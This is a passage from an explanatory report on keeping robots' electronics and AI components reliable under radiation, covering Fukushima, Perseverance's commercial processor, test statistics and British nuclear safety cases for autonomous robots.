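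Both the dose rate and the rated dose used to estimate a part's lifetime can be wrong. The dosimeter in Unit 2's fibrescope responds differently to different gamma rays, so TEPCO gives two values for the highest dose rate it measured inside the pressure vessel: 4.7 Gy per hour if the source is caesium-137 and 9.1 if it is cobalt-60. A part would last about twice as long at the lower rate. Makers' ratings are also unreliable, as TEPCO found with the Unit 2 arm's cameras. JAEA's *Radiation resistance* adds that some equipment fell short even in tests that matched conditions on site, and attributes the 2024 camera failure to charge that radiation had built up on the circuit board.

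When engineers had no test results, they used cautious rules. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, describe a guideline that JAEA drew up in 2011 from 1980s and 1990s data. The guideline put the tolerance of processors and camera chips at around 50 Sv and limited machines to 20 to 30 Sv. The engineers who prepared rescue robots for Fukushima tested the actual parts. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* reports that these would last more than 100 hours at 0.1 Gy per hour, with a safety margin. Over 100 hours that is 10 Gy, which the same parts would absorb in less than ten minutes on Unit 2's rail.

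The table below compares measured and rated radiation tolerances. The figures for Quince and the notebook computer come from Cho and Jeong (2014), in *A Performance Evaluation of a Notebook PC*, and those for the arm's cameras from TEPCO (2025). The rest come from West and colleagues. The last two columns show how long each part would take to absorb that dose at the highest rate TEPCO estimated in Unit 3 and on Unit 2's rail.

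| Equipment | Dose | Result | At 7.5 Gy/h | At 70 Gy/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP Core robot computer | 111 Gy | Failed (average of five) | 15 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Quince's camera | Just over 169 Gy | Failed | 23 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Quince's processor board | 200 Gy | Still working | 27 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Notebook computer | About 225 Gy | Failed | 30 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Radiation-hardened processors | 1,000–10,000 Gy | Typical ratings | 6–56 days | 14 hours–6 days |
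| New cameras for the Unit 2 arm | About 60,000 Gy | Highest test dose | 11 months | 5 weeks |

The UP Core is a cheap computer about the size of a playing card that several nuclear inspection robots already use. West and colleagues irradiated five of the boards, and all failed between 103 and 117 Gy. Each worked normally until its current suddenly dropped, and switching it off and on did not revive it. The weak part was a voltage converter, not the processor, and some boards ran again when the researchers raised the supply voltage. They suggest monitoring the converter so that the robot can leave before the converter fails. They delivered the whole dose in 3 to 14 minutes and warn that the boards might behave differently at very low dose rates, such as those in a waste store.

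Shielding protects a robot's electronics only up to a point, because higher doses require heavier shields. With a safety factor of 1.5, a UP Core board can withstand 74 Gy. A robot working five hours a day, five days a week, at 0.1 Gy per hour would absorb 125 Gy in a 50-week year. If the gamma rays came from caesium, a 0.8-kilogram tungsten box would shield the board enough for it to last the year. Protecting the board from 10,000 Gy would require a 17.4-kilogram box, and a common inspection robot can carry only about 20 kilograms.

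### Hardened chips, error correction and voting

Engineers can also buy chips designed to resist radiation, but these are slow and, according to West and colleagues, cost about a thousand times as much as ordinary ones. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares Perseverance's hardened main processor, the RAD750, with a Snapdragon 801, a phone processor that the rover also carries. The RAD750 runs at 133 megahertz, while the Snapdragon has four cores running at 2.36 gigahertz. But in a simulation of a harsh orbit around the Earth, the Snapdragon had about 4,300 uncorrected bit flips a day, while the RAD750 had 13, which its memory corrected.

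Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The simplest check bit records whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which reveals that a bit has flipped but not which one. With several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data, the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct one flip or detect two in each group. The computer also has to read through its memory regularly to correct single flips before a second occurs in the same group.

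Error correction protects stored data but not calculations. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a commercial Nvidia computer on a satellite. The engineers checked every file on the computer after six months and again after a year, and found no corruption. They never deliberately checked its graphics processor's calculations, although they saw no sign of trouble.

Tests of a Google AI chip in a proton beam suggest that answers computed under radiation should be checked. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that the chip gave a wrong result without any error message about once every 0.17 Gy. At the 1.5 Gy a year expected in a shielded low orbit, that would happen about nine times a year, or roughly once in 3 million answers if the chip gave one a second. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 20 Gy. The chip could therefore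 easily survive five years in that orbit, but it might last less than three hours at the worst spot in Unit 3 if gamma rays affected it as protons do.

Voting can catch wrong calculations as well as flipped bits. Three units do the same job and the majority decides, so the group fails only if at least two units fail. If each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

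3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent. The voting circuit must also work. If two units fail and give different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the voter can detect the disagreement but cannot identify the correct answer.

Units exposed to the same accumulated dose do not fail independently. Three UP Core boards in one robot would absorb almost the same dose and would all fail between about 103 and 117 Gy, so the extra boards would be of little use outside that range. As with the pond robot's two sensors, even a modest shared cause of failure makes the group much less reliable. If a tenth of each unit's failures came from something that affected all three, such as a surge in a common power supply, the group would fail about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as if the units failed independently.

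### The commercial processor on Perseverance

JPL relied on repeated calculations rather than extra hardware for reliability when it used the Snapdragon processor to find Perseverance's position on an orbital map. This task, called global localisation, affects where the rover can drive. The processor sits in the base station through which the rover used to communicate with Ingenuity.

The rover needs this because the uncertainty in its position grows as it drives. Its software assumes an error of 5 per cent of the distance travelled, or 50 per cent where visual odometry fails, and enlarges the keep-out zones to match. On sol 385 the uncertainty reached 27 metres. The enlarged zones blocked its route, and it stopped after 14 metres. After people worked out its actual position, it drove another 245 metres on the next sol.

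For global localisation, the rover takes a panorama of five stereo image pairs. The Snapdragon turns them into a view from above and finds the best match on the map. Verma and colleagues tested the method on 264 panoramas from earlier stops. Its typical error was 0.36 metres, and 99 per cent of the results were within 0.93 metres of the positions found by human specialists.

In the original design, the Snapdragon did the calculation twice, restarting in between, and the rover accepted the result only if both answers matched exactly. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, would reveal corrupted files. The engineers expected about 10 upsets a day on Mars when the Sun was most active. A three-minute run would then have about a 2 per cent chance of an upset (10 × 3/1,440), and both runs would be affected about once in 2,300 attempts. Even then, the rover would accept a wrong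 result only if both runs produced the same wrong answer.

#### Weak bits

The first complete test on Mars, in December 2024, failed because one picture arrived corrupted. In January 2025, both runs finished, but their results differed by 1 millimetre, so they failed the check. The engineers suspected an isolated radiation error until small differences kept appearing in later runs.

The cause was weak bits. The Snapdragon's memory stores each 1 as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip reads and rewrites every bit about 16 times a second. In a weak bit, the charge leaks away before the next rewrite, and the 1 becomes a 0. Either radiation or age can weaken a bit, and Nash and colleagues have not established which did so here.

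In June 2025, the team wrote known patterns to 1 gigabyte of the memory and read them back after different delays. Two addresses failed with no delay, 14 failed after 5 seconds, and 14 failed after 30 seconds. Most were the same addresses each time. Maimone and colleagues report that later tests found at least 46 weak bits in 2 gigabytes, or less than one bit in 300 million. NASA reports about 25 in 1 gigabyte.

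Running a calculation twice is a less reliable check when the memory has weak bits. Restarting the computer between runs clears an ordinary upset, so the two runs are nearly independent, but it doesn't repair a weak bit. If both runs happened to put the same data in the same damaged cell, they could produce the same wrong answer.

The engineers therefore wrote a program that reserves the blocks of memory, or pages, known to contain weak bits so that nothing else can use them. In its first trials, in August 2025, it worked once and failed twice. In the successful trial it reserved 29 pages, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors. The engineers then reduced the amount of memory the program claimed while searching for those pages, and it worked three times out of three.

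New weak bits still appeared, so the team also relaxed the rule that the two answers must match exactly. The rover's hardened main computer compares them and now accepts a result if the positions, and the estimates of uncertainty, agree to within 10 centimetres. The looser rule reduces accuracy only slightly, because each pixel of the orbital map covers 25 to 50 centimetres of ground. Most of the memory holds pictures, so a weak bit usually changes the brightness of one pixel and moves the answer by less than a centimetre.

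On sol 1762, 2 February 2026, Perseverance accepted a position from the Snapdragon for the first time, just after driving 159 metres autonomously. The first attempt failed because of a corrupted picture, but the next two gave identical results. The rover shifted its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres. The process succeeded again on sol 1775, with no failed attempts.

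Agreement between runs is good evidence that the processor worked correctly, but not that the program found the right location. If the program matched the panorama to the wrong patch of ground, it would do so in every run. The rover would then shrink its keep-out zones based on a false position, which is more dangerous than leaving its position uncertain. JPL's other protections against this include a minimum confidence for each match and a limit on how far one result can move the rover's position estimate. The main evidence that the method works is its record on the 264 earlier panoramas.

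### Neural networks in a particle beam

Radiation can also turn a random fault into a repeated error. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a commercial chip in a proton beam. They repeatedly gave it the same ten pictures in random order. In one block of 100, it got the first 61 right and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the pictures showed a bird.

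Nothing else looked wrong. The answers arrived on time, the operating system reported no errors, and the power readings and a limited memory test were normal. A watchdog timer would not have detected the fault, because the program was still running. The 39 answers took less than a second, but the fault disappeared only when the experiment reloaded the chip's configuration, as it did after every block. A robot that reloaded once a day might act on such answers for hours.

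The chip had no protection against radiation, and the beam was far more intense than the radiation on Mars, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen there. It does show that a robot has to check the network's answers as well as whether the program is running. For example, it could regularly test the network on a picture whose correct answer it already has.

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues tested a different kind of network, which passes signals as brief spikes and can keep learning while in use. It recognised handwritten digits with about 82 per cent accuracy. In a neutron beam, its accuracy held steady during runs of about 20 minutes but suddenly collapsed in two of six four-hour runs.

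The researchers had also counted 492 bit flips in the network's memory and used the rate to simulate longer exposures. The simulated accuracy mostly declined gradually, and continued learning often slowed the decline. The simulation did not reproduce the sudden collapses, probably because faults outside the modelled memory caused them. Learning protects the network using less memory than voting, which would have tripled the network's memory from 36 to 108 kilobytes. But learning compensates for only some faults, and it changes the network while it is in use.

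### What tests without a failure can show

A learned component, such as an image classifier, is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It can fail even when the hardware works perfectly. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often the robot encounters images that the network gets wrong. For a safety function, engineers want to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed.

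Suppose a component passes *n* independent tests, and its true probability of failure is *p*. As with the walking robot's 70 rounds at JET, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set the chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

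*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A component with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If one test fails, engineers need about 47,000 tests in total.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at two tests a day |
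|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1.1% | 4 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 41 years |

The first row applies to global localisation, which made no serious errors on 264 panoramas. It isn't learned software, but the same arithmetic applies. The result is consistent with a serious error at as many as one stop in 88, or more if the engineers adjusted the program using the same panoramas. At one localisation a sol, a rate of one in 88 could mean about four serious errors a year.

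The bound also depends on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy for a robot in a wrecked reactor or on Mars.

#### Independent tests

A camera can record 30,000 pictures in under 20 minutes, but pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same test. If tests come in groups of *m*, and *r* measures how similar the results are within a group (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), *n* tests are worth only about

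*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 30,000 pictures in groups of 100 and *r* = 0.5, that is about 590, and the upper bound rises from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. Failures do bunch together in practice, as the visual odometry failures near Lookout Hill did.

#### Conditions like those of use

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) stresses that training data should represent the job a system will do, and that engineers should measure its performance on completely separate test data. It also warns that thorough testing can miss defects that lie between the test cases.

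If a classifier correctly identifies all 30,000 independent test pictures, but only 300 of them show fog, the upper bound on its failure rate in fog is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the robot spends half its time in fog, the overall bound is roughly 0.5 per cent, 50 times the bound calculated from all 30,000 pictures. Engineers can make this correction only for conditions they know about, and before the drones entered Unit 3, nobody could have said how much of the flying would be in fog.

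#### Unchanged software

Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a network to correct one mistake may introduce others, so strictly engineers have to restart the test count. A component that keeps learning in use soon differs from the version they tested. ONR notes that such a system adapts more easily to new surroundings but may become unsafe as its behaviour changes. The report mostly assumes systems that stop learning before installation.

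Radiation can break this assumption even without an update. The network that output "bird" 39 times had correctly classified all ten pictures before the beam was turned on. Those tests were sound evidence about the network, but after the fault the chip no longer ran it correctly.

### Simulation and service records

A computer can run 30,000 simulated tests in days and vary the fog, lighting and obstacles, but the results describe performance in the simulated world. If *q* is the share of real situations that the simulation gets wrong in a way that could hide a failure, then after *n* runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is about 3/*n* + *q*. More runs reduce only 3/*n*, so if *q* is 1 per cent, even a million successful runs leave the bound at about 1 per cent. Engineers need data from the real site to measure *q*.

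JPL's preparations for global localisation show how good test equipment can miss faults. The team's simulator could run a complete test in under a minute but left out the hardware. The team also spent over 100 hours testing on the full-size replica rover, which has almost the same hardware but doesn't experience Martian temperatures or radiation. When the first picture failed to transfer on Mars, the engineers sent the same files through the replica without trouble. Testing on the replica could not have revealed the weak bits, because they were in the chip on Mars.

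Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that few remain. A failure in simulation is worth investigating whatever the value of *q*. Engineers can also use simulated runs to identify the hardest situations and focus their limited real tests on those.

Service records come from real conditions, but a new job may put different demands on the same equipment. The Snapdragon had already supported Ingenuity's 72 flights, and engineers had traced at least four anomalies on that mission to upsets. Its earlier job of relaying messages probably used much less memory than comparing pictures does, so weak bits could go unnoticed for longer. Nash and colleagues think weak bits also explain some earlier base station errors that nobody understood at the time.

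#### Combining evidence from different places

Bayesian inference can combine simulations, service records and a few tests on site. Engineers begin with a prior, which states how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and revise it as evidence arrives. One method gives each test from elsewhere a weight *w* between 0 and 1, according to how well it represents the new site. Suppose a robot has passed 30,000 tests in a mock-up and 300 in the reactor. If *w* is 0.1, the tests together count as 3,300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.09 per cent. If *w* is 0.01, they count as 600, and the bound is 0.5 per cent. The choice of *w* affects the bound more than anything in the data, and for a place nobody has visited it is largely a matter of judgement.

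Conservative Bayesian inference, which ONR's 2021 report includes among ways to strengthen a reliability claim, needs less judgement. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. They then assume the least favourable prior that fits the statement. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

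0.9 × 0.9999^*n* ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This method reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 without any prior. But if the engineers can justify only 50 per cent confidence at the start, they need about 3,270 tests. The method reduces testing only if they already have good reasons to trust the component, such as a careful design and a relevant record, and they need evidence for those reasons too.

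Engineers can also update the estimate during a mission, which is useful when a robot enters an unknown place. Suppose they think there is a 70 per cent chance that a room is like their test area, where the robot fails once every 1,000 metres, and a 30 per cent chance that it is much harder, with a failure every 50 metres. If the robot covers 100 metres without failing, the chance that the room is like the test area rises to 94 per cent. A failure in the next metre would lower it to 44 per cent, and the operators might then shorten the robot's trips or take over the steering.

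However, the calculation can only compare the possibilities that people put into it. If the floor at the far end of the room has rusted through and nobody included that possibility, every metre the robot crosses safely will make the room look safer until the robot reaches the hole.

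## The safety case for independent operation, premise by premise

To show that a robot is safe to leave alone, someone has to connect a guard's failure rate and a classifier's test results to the harm the robot could do in a particular place. In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site does this in a safety case, which ONR's inspectors assess.

Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues began a trial safety case for a real glovebox with two robot arms and a hypothetical AI (*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, 2024). The AI would use cameras to find a radioactive sample, then decide how to move, cut, clean and package it. Their work contributed to the 2023 ONR/Environment Agency workshops, a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test a safety argument without asking for a formal decision.

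### Claims, arguments and evidence

A British safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that has to be true, such as "the arms cannot break through the glovebox wall". The evidence might be a calculation of the greatest force the arms can exert and a strength test on the wall. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, if the wall can take more force than the arms can produce, it will hold whatever the AI does. This structure helps a critic find the weak point. For example, the strength test may have used a blunt arm, although the robot sometimes holds a cutting tool.

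For the workshops, Adelard drafted a case with three main claims: the requirements are complete enough, the system meets them when it is installed, and it will go on meeting them. A further claim is that a system that meets the requirements is acceptably safe. If that claim is false, a robot can pass every test and still be dangerous.

The case also has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A company must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed for the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a company can't reject a measure just because its burdens slightly outweigh its benefits. It also can't use ALARP to justify an intolerable risk.

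For a robot that works without supervision, the argument needs six premises:

1. The hazards are known.
2. The risk is tolerable even if the AI fails.
3. The guards are independent and reliable.
4. The robot stays within its operating envelope, or detects that it has left.
5. It then reaches a safe state in time for people to act.
6. Autonomy is better than the alternatives, including sending people in or leaving the hazard alone.

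Doubts about the premises add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the six, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 × 5 = 30 per cent. But engineers can rely less on one premise by strengthening another. For example, a stronger glovebox makes it less important that a guard stops every collision.

### The hazards are known

Mulvana and colleagues looked for hazards with SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method from the University of York. SACE has eight stages, which run from describing where the robot will work to verifying the finished system. The early stages work like this:

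1. Engineers describe the surroundings, what the robot can do and the situations in which it has to make a decision.
2. For each decision, they list the options open to the robot.
3. They compare the real situation with what the robot's software may have concluded about it.
4. They rate how badly each mismatch could end.
5. They write a safety requirement to prevent the serious ones.

One of the decisions is whether an arm carrying an object should continue along its path. The dangerous case is a mismatch:

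| Real situation | Software concludes the path is clear | Software concludes the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The path is clear | The arm carries on safely | The arm stops or detours needlessly |
| The arm's mounting frame is in the way | The arm hits the frame and may breach the glovebox | The arm stops or goes round |

To address one hazard, the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame while travelling. Another hazard was that an arm might grasp a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, damaging the object or spreading contamination inside the box, so the robot must check that it has the right tool.

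Engineers can meet some of these requirements with hardware. Others depend on the learned vision software, for which the team recommends a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers using AMLAS start with the safety requirements for the learned component and collect evidence at each stage, from data and training to testing and installation. "Keep a safe separation" specifies no distance, so someone must decide how many millimetres are safe and how accurately the software must locate the frame.

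Hazards are easy to search for in the glovebox because its operators control the lighting, humidity and pressure. The team found that harm to people was limited to cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, if the whole system failed, direct exposure. There were still too many situations to analyse, so the team narrowed the study to four tasks, including grasping an object and preparing to cut a sample. They had completed about 40 per cent of the project when they wrote.

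Nobody can prove that such a list of hazards is complete. SACE gives engineers no way to check that they have considered every relevant condition, and Mulvana and colleagues relied on review by their peers. Reviewers with the same background may overlook the same things. The list would be much less complete for a wrecked reactor, where the surroundings are partly unknown.

Engineers can partly compensate with protections that work whatever the cause. A strong wall holds whether the arm hits it because of a shadow, a worn motor or something nobody thought of. The workshop participants also suggested watching for unexpected effects, such as more dust or waste than the process should produce. Neither precaution helps against a kind of harm that is missing from the list.

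### The risk is tolerable even if the AI fails

The workshop participants concluded that nobody could yet quantify the AI's reliability. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grade for the reliability of a safety function, had failed. They also worried that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI will fail, with a probability of 1.

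The participants decided that autonomous operation mainly required replacing the ordinary glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. The safety case would then depend on proving that the glovebox is safe, rather than the AI. The alternatives were to use weaker arms or arrange the box so that the arms couldn't hit the wall.

The sum is simple. Suppose the robot makes 200 runs a year and the AI heads for a collision in every one. If a guard fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected number of collisions is

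200 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year

or one every five years on average. The chance of at least one collision in any given year is about 18 per cent. If a collision could release radioactive material, this is unlikely to be good enough. Now suppose that the stronger containment would fail in only one collision in 100.

| Assumption about the AI | Protection | Expected result | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
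| Heads for a collision in every run | Guard | 0.2 collisions a year | 5 years |
| Heads for a collision in every run | Guard and containment | 0.002 breaches a year | 500 years |
| Heads for a collision in 1 run in 100 | Guard and containment | 0.00002 breaches a year | 50,000 years |

The second barrier reduces the risk a hundredfold only if it fails independently of the guard. A heavy, sharp tool could defeat both, because the arm would take longer to stop and would hit the wall harder. If a tenth of the guard's failures involve a tool that is certain to pierce the wall, the expected number of breaches is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0218 a year, or one every 46 years instead of every 500. The wrong tool therefore endangers the containment as well as the sample.

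A probability of 1 must also be specified as per run or per movement. If a run consists of 50 movements and the AI heads for the wall in each of them, there are 10,000 demands on the guard a year and the expected number of collisions rises to 10. The figure of 200 demands a year holds only if the guard's first intervention ends the run and the arms can't move again until a person has found out why the guard tripped.

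A strong wall doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Participants asked whether the robot could cause a criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by crushing fissile material into a different shape or bringing in something that slows neutrons. By the same logic as the stronger wall, the robot can't cause a criticality if operators never allow enough fissile material into the box to sustain a reaction in any arrangement.

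This assumption can understate how safe the AI is, and the company has to make up the difference with stronger equipment. In the table, an AI that headed for a collision in only one run in 100 would be a hundred times safer than the safety case assumes. The drawback is greatest when the AI's skill makes the work safer. If an AI watches for leaks but engineers assume that it misses every one, it contributes nothing to the safety case, and the company also needs a conventional leak detector.

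### The guards are independent and reliable

If the case assumes that the AI always fails, the guard's figure of 1 in 1,000 needs strong evidence. British regulators expect two kinds of support for safety software. The first is production excellence, which means the makers followed good practice from the specification to the final tests, using recognised standards and quality control. The second is independent confidence-building measures, which are checks on the finished product by people who didn't develop it, such as code analysis and tests. The regulators want both because a careful developer can still misunderstand the task, and an outside tester can't find every fault in badly made software.

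This suits a guard that follows a few fixed rules but suits a neural network poorly, because nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, points out that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result, and concludes that an AI component can't at present reach the reliability of conventional software. For AI, the accompanying route map suggests replacing the two supports with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence about particular properties.

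Designers can avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the guard, as in the pond robot's whiskers and Safe-ROS's single rule. A glovebox needs a more elaborate guard, because the arms have to touch things to work and can't be stopped at every contact. The workshop participants suggested that a conventional program could check each short movement separately instead of relying on one system to track the arm's overall position. They also thought that a robot's record over many hours of industrial service could be part of the evidence, at least for modest reliability claims.

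Even a separate device may not catch important errors. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal for sorting nuclear waste in which an AI picks out particular items by sight and a gamma detector then checks whether they are radioactive. The AI currently finds about 80 per cent of these items. If the detector examines only what the AI has picked out, it can catch the AI's false alarms, but about 20 in every 100 of the items the AI is meant to find will go unchecked. A detector that scanned all the waste would be a true second barrier.

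### The robot stays in its operating envelope or detects leaving it

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks that the AI's inputs are within the range it was designed for. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, and a behaviour monitor checks that its outputs stay within safe bounds.

Health monitors are the weakest of these, because they are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs. Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard warns against treating the score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. Programs meant to detect unfamiliar inputs learn from the same data as the AI, so they may be unreliable on the same inputs. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them.

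The objection is that recognising that a scene is unfamiliar can be as hard as interpreting it. Engineers can answer this by limiting the robot to conditions that simple instruments can check. If the vision software needs good light, they can add lamps and a light meter, and stop the robot when the reading is too low. A separate device can also limit how far the arm reaches and how hard it pushes. This works well in a glovebox. It is harder at Fukushima because operators can't control the fog, even if they put lamps on the robot.

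Adelard notes that one of AI's main benefits is that it can deal with situations it has not met before. A robot restricted to a narrower envelope of tested conditions loses much of that benefit. If the envelope is narrow enough, ordinary automation may be sufficient.

The envelope can also shift while the robot stays where it is, because motors wear, cameras age and operators change the process. The workshop participants recommended freezing the AI's software and controlling any changes to it. They thought a system that kept learning in use was unlikely to be justifiable for safety purposes. Because small changes in lighting or temperature can affect the AI, they also wanted engineers to carry out on site some tests normally done at the factory. Whenever the AI moves to a new job, they wanted engineers to assume that the old training data are inadequate.

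### The robot reaches a safe state in time for people to act

According to the workshop participants, people should need to operate the glovebox only when the AI fails. The system should then enter a safe state, show clearly what went wrong and give the operator time to decide what to do. Stopping the arms is usually enough, since the sealed box can hold the material for as long as necessary.

Under SACE, engineers also define reduced operating domains, which are the tasks the robot may still do after part of it has failed. For example, a robot that loses the camera on its arm might be allowed to put down the sample using the wider view from the glovebox cameras, but not to start a cut. This makes recovery easier, but engineers have to show that each reduced domain is safe too.

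A human supervisor may have plenty of time and still be unable to help. Adelard warns that designers often add a supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they can't readily detect or explain. To help, the supervisor needs the authority to overrule the AI, as well as the information and practice that any handover requires.

Adelard thinks the safety case could not succeed if clearing up after a failure were far more dangerous than the original task, because it would require too much confidence in the AI. The glovebox therefore needs a way to replace parts such as cameras without anyone putting their hands inside. On Mars, nobody can carry out such a repair, so the robot's spare parts have to be on board already.

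### Autonomy is better than the alternatives

A robot can satisfy the first five premises without being useful, so the company also has to show that the AI does the job better than something simpler. Adelard observes that if every possible output is safe, the safety argument would work equally well for a random number generator.

Assuming that the AI always fails is no help here, because a robot that fails in every run brings no benefit. The company needs a second calculation with a realistic failure rate. Suppose a technician who processes a sample by hand receives 0.05 millisieverts (mSv), so that 200 samples a year cost 10 mSv in total. Suppose also that each time the robot fails, a technician receives 0.2 mSv while recovering it and finishing the job. If the robot fails in a share *f* of its runs, the yearly dose is

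200 × *f* × 0.2 = 40*f* mSv

If it fails in 5 per cent of runs, the dose is 2 mSv, a saving of 8. It breaks even with manual work at 25 per cent. If it fails every time, the dose is 40 mSv, four times as much as before. (These figures are invented.)

A company needs far less evidence to show that the AI is useful than to rely on it for safety. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 11 independent successful runs in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the AI's failure rate is below 25 per cent, since 0.75^11 is about 0.04. Showing that the guard fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

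Remote control would avoid most of the same radiation dose, however, and simple automation might too. Mulvana and colleagues found that fixed automated behaviour could easily replace the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases. They also expect an AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety work, at least at first. The AI's main advantage over remote control is that it could work continuously and does not depend on glovebox operators, who are scarce and take a long time to train.

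Speed also matters to safety when the material is dangerous where it is. In this invented example, a store of old waste has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious release each year until somebody empties it:

| Option | Time | Risk from the waste | Risk from the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robot | 5 years | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.35% |
| Remotely controlled robot | 8 years | 0.40% | 0.02% | 0.42% |
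| Leave the waste alone | 20 years | 1.00% | None | 1.00%, with the waste still there |

The autonomous robot is the best choice here, even though its work is five times as risky. If remote control took six years instead of eight, its total risk would fall to 0.32 per cent, making it the better option. Whether autonomy is ALARP can therefore depend on how much faster it is, which nobody knows until they have tried both. At Fukushima, moving the robot has often been a small part of the job, which weakens the argument from speed.

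### The British position by April 2026

ONR has become more open to AI, though mainly for limited tasks. In 2021, researchers working for ONR found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but its detailed guidance needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. In April 2024, ONR stated that nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector had yet used AI for a critical safety or security function.

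That September, ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The three regulators agreed that no method existed to quantify an AI component's failure probability. They recommended using the simplest suitable technology and putting simple protections around an AI so that its unknown failures can't cause harm. They classify AI by how much autonomy it has and how serious its failure would be. Under this scheme, a stronger glovebox moves the robot from the serious group to the minor one, even though the robot's autonomy stays the same.

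CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also gave the example of a glovebox, where they wrote that the risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of lower doses to operators. That comparison depends on how strong the glovebox is and on whether remote control would reduce the dose just as much. The regulators' principles are neither requirements nor formal guidance, and approval by one regulator doesn't bind the others.

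ONR ran a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, with companies including Sellafield Ltd and Rolls-Royce Submarines. In both of its cases, the AI would interpret images rather than plan a robot's movements. In one, an AI would examine X-ray images of welds first, and a human specialist would then review those with significant defects and a sample of the rest. The other covered the waste-sorting proposal and an AI that would judge how runny radioactive sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a container. Each AI would be frozen after training and would do a single task. The participants also studied AMLAS as an example of how to assure machine learning.

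The weld system's target is a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence. Developers could demonstrate this with as few as 29 independent defects if the AI found them all, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. This doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, because the target describes how well the AI does on a set of test pictures. A safety case would still need to deal with the defects it misses and with welds unlike those in the test.

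ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. It also reported signs that suitable design of the whole system may allow companies to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. But researchers had still not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. When announcing the results, ONR went further than its report and stated that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules. The report is based on limited information, isn't a formal regulatory position, and makes the safety of each application conditional on its detailed design.

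Since 2023, therefore, what regulators are willing to consider has changed more than what anyone can prove about AI. Adelard still expects approval of a fully autonomous robot to be practical only where the work has no safety significance or where outside limits make everything the robot could do safe. It gives the example of a robot in an enclosed space, similar to the one the stronger glovebox would provide.

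### Approval at Fukushima

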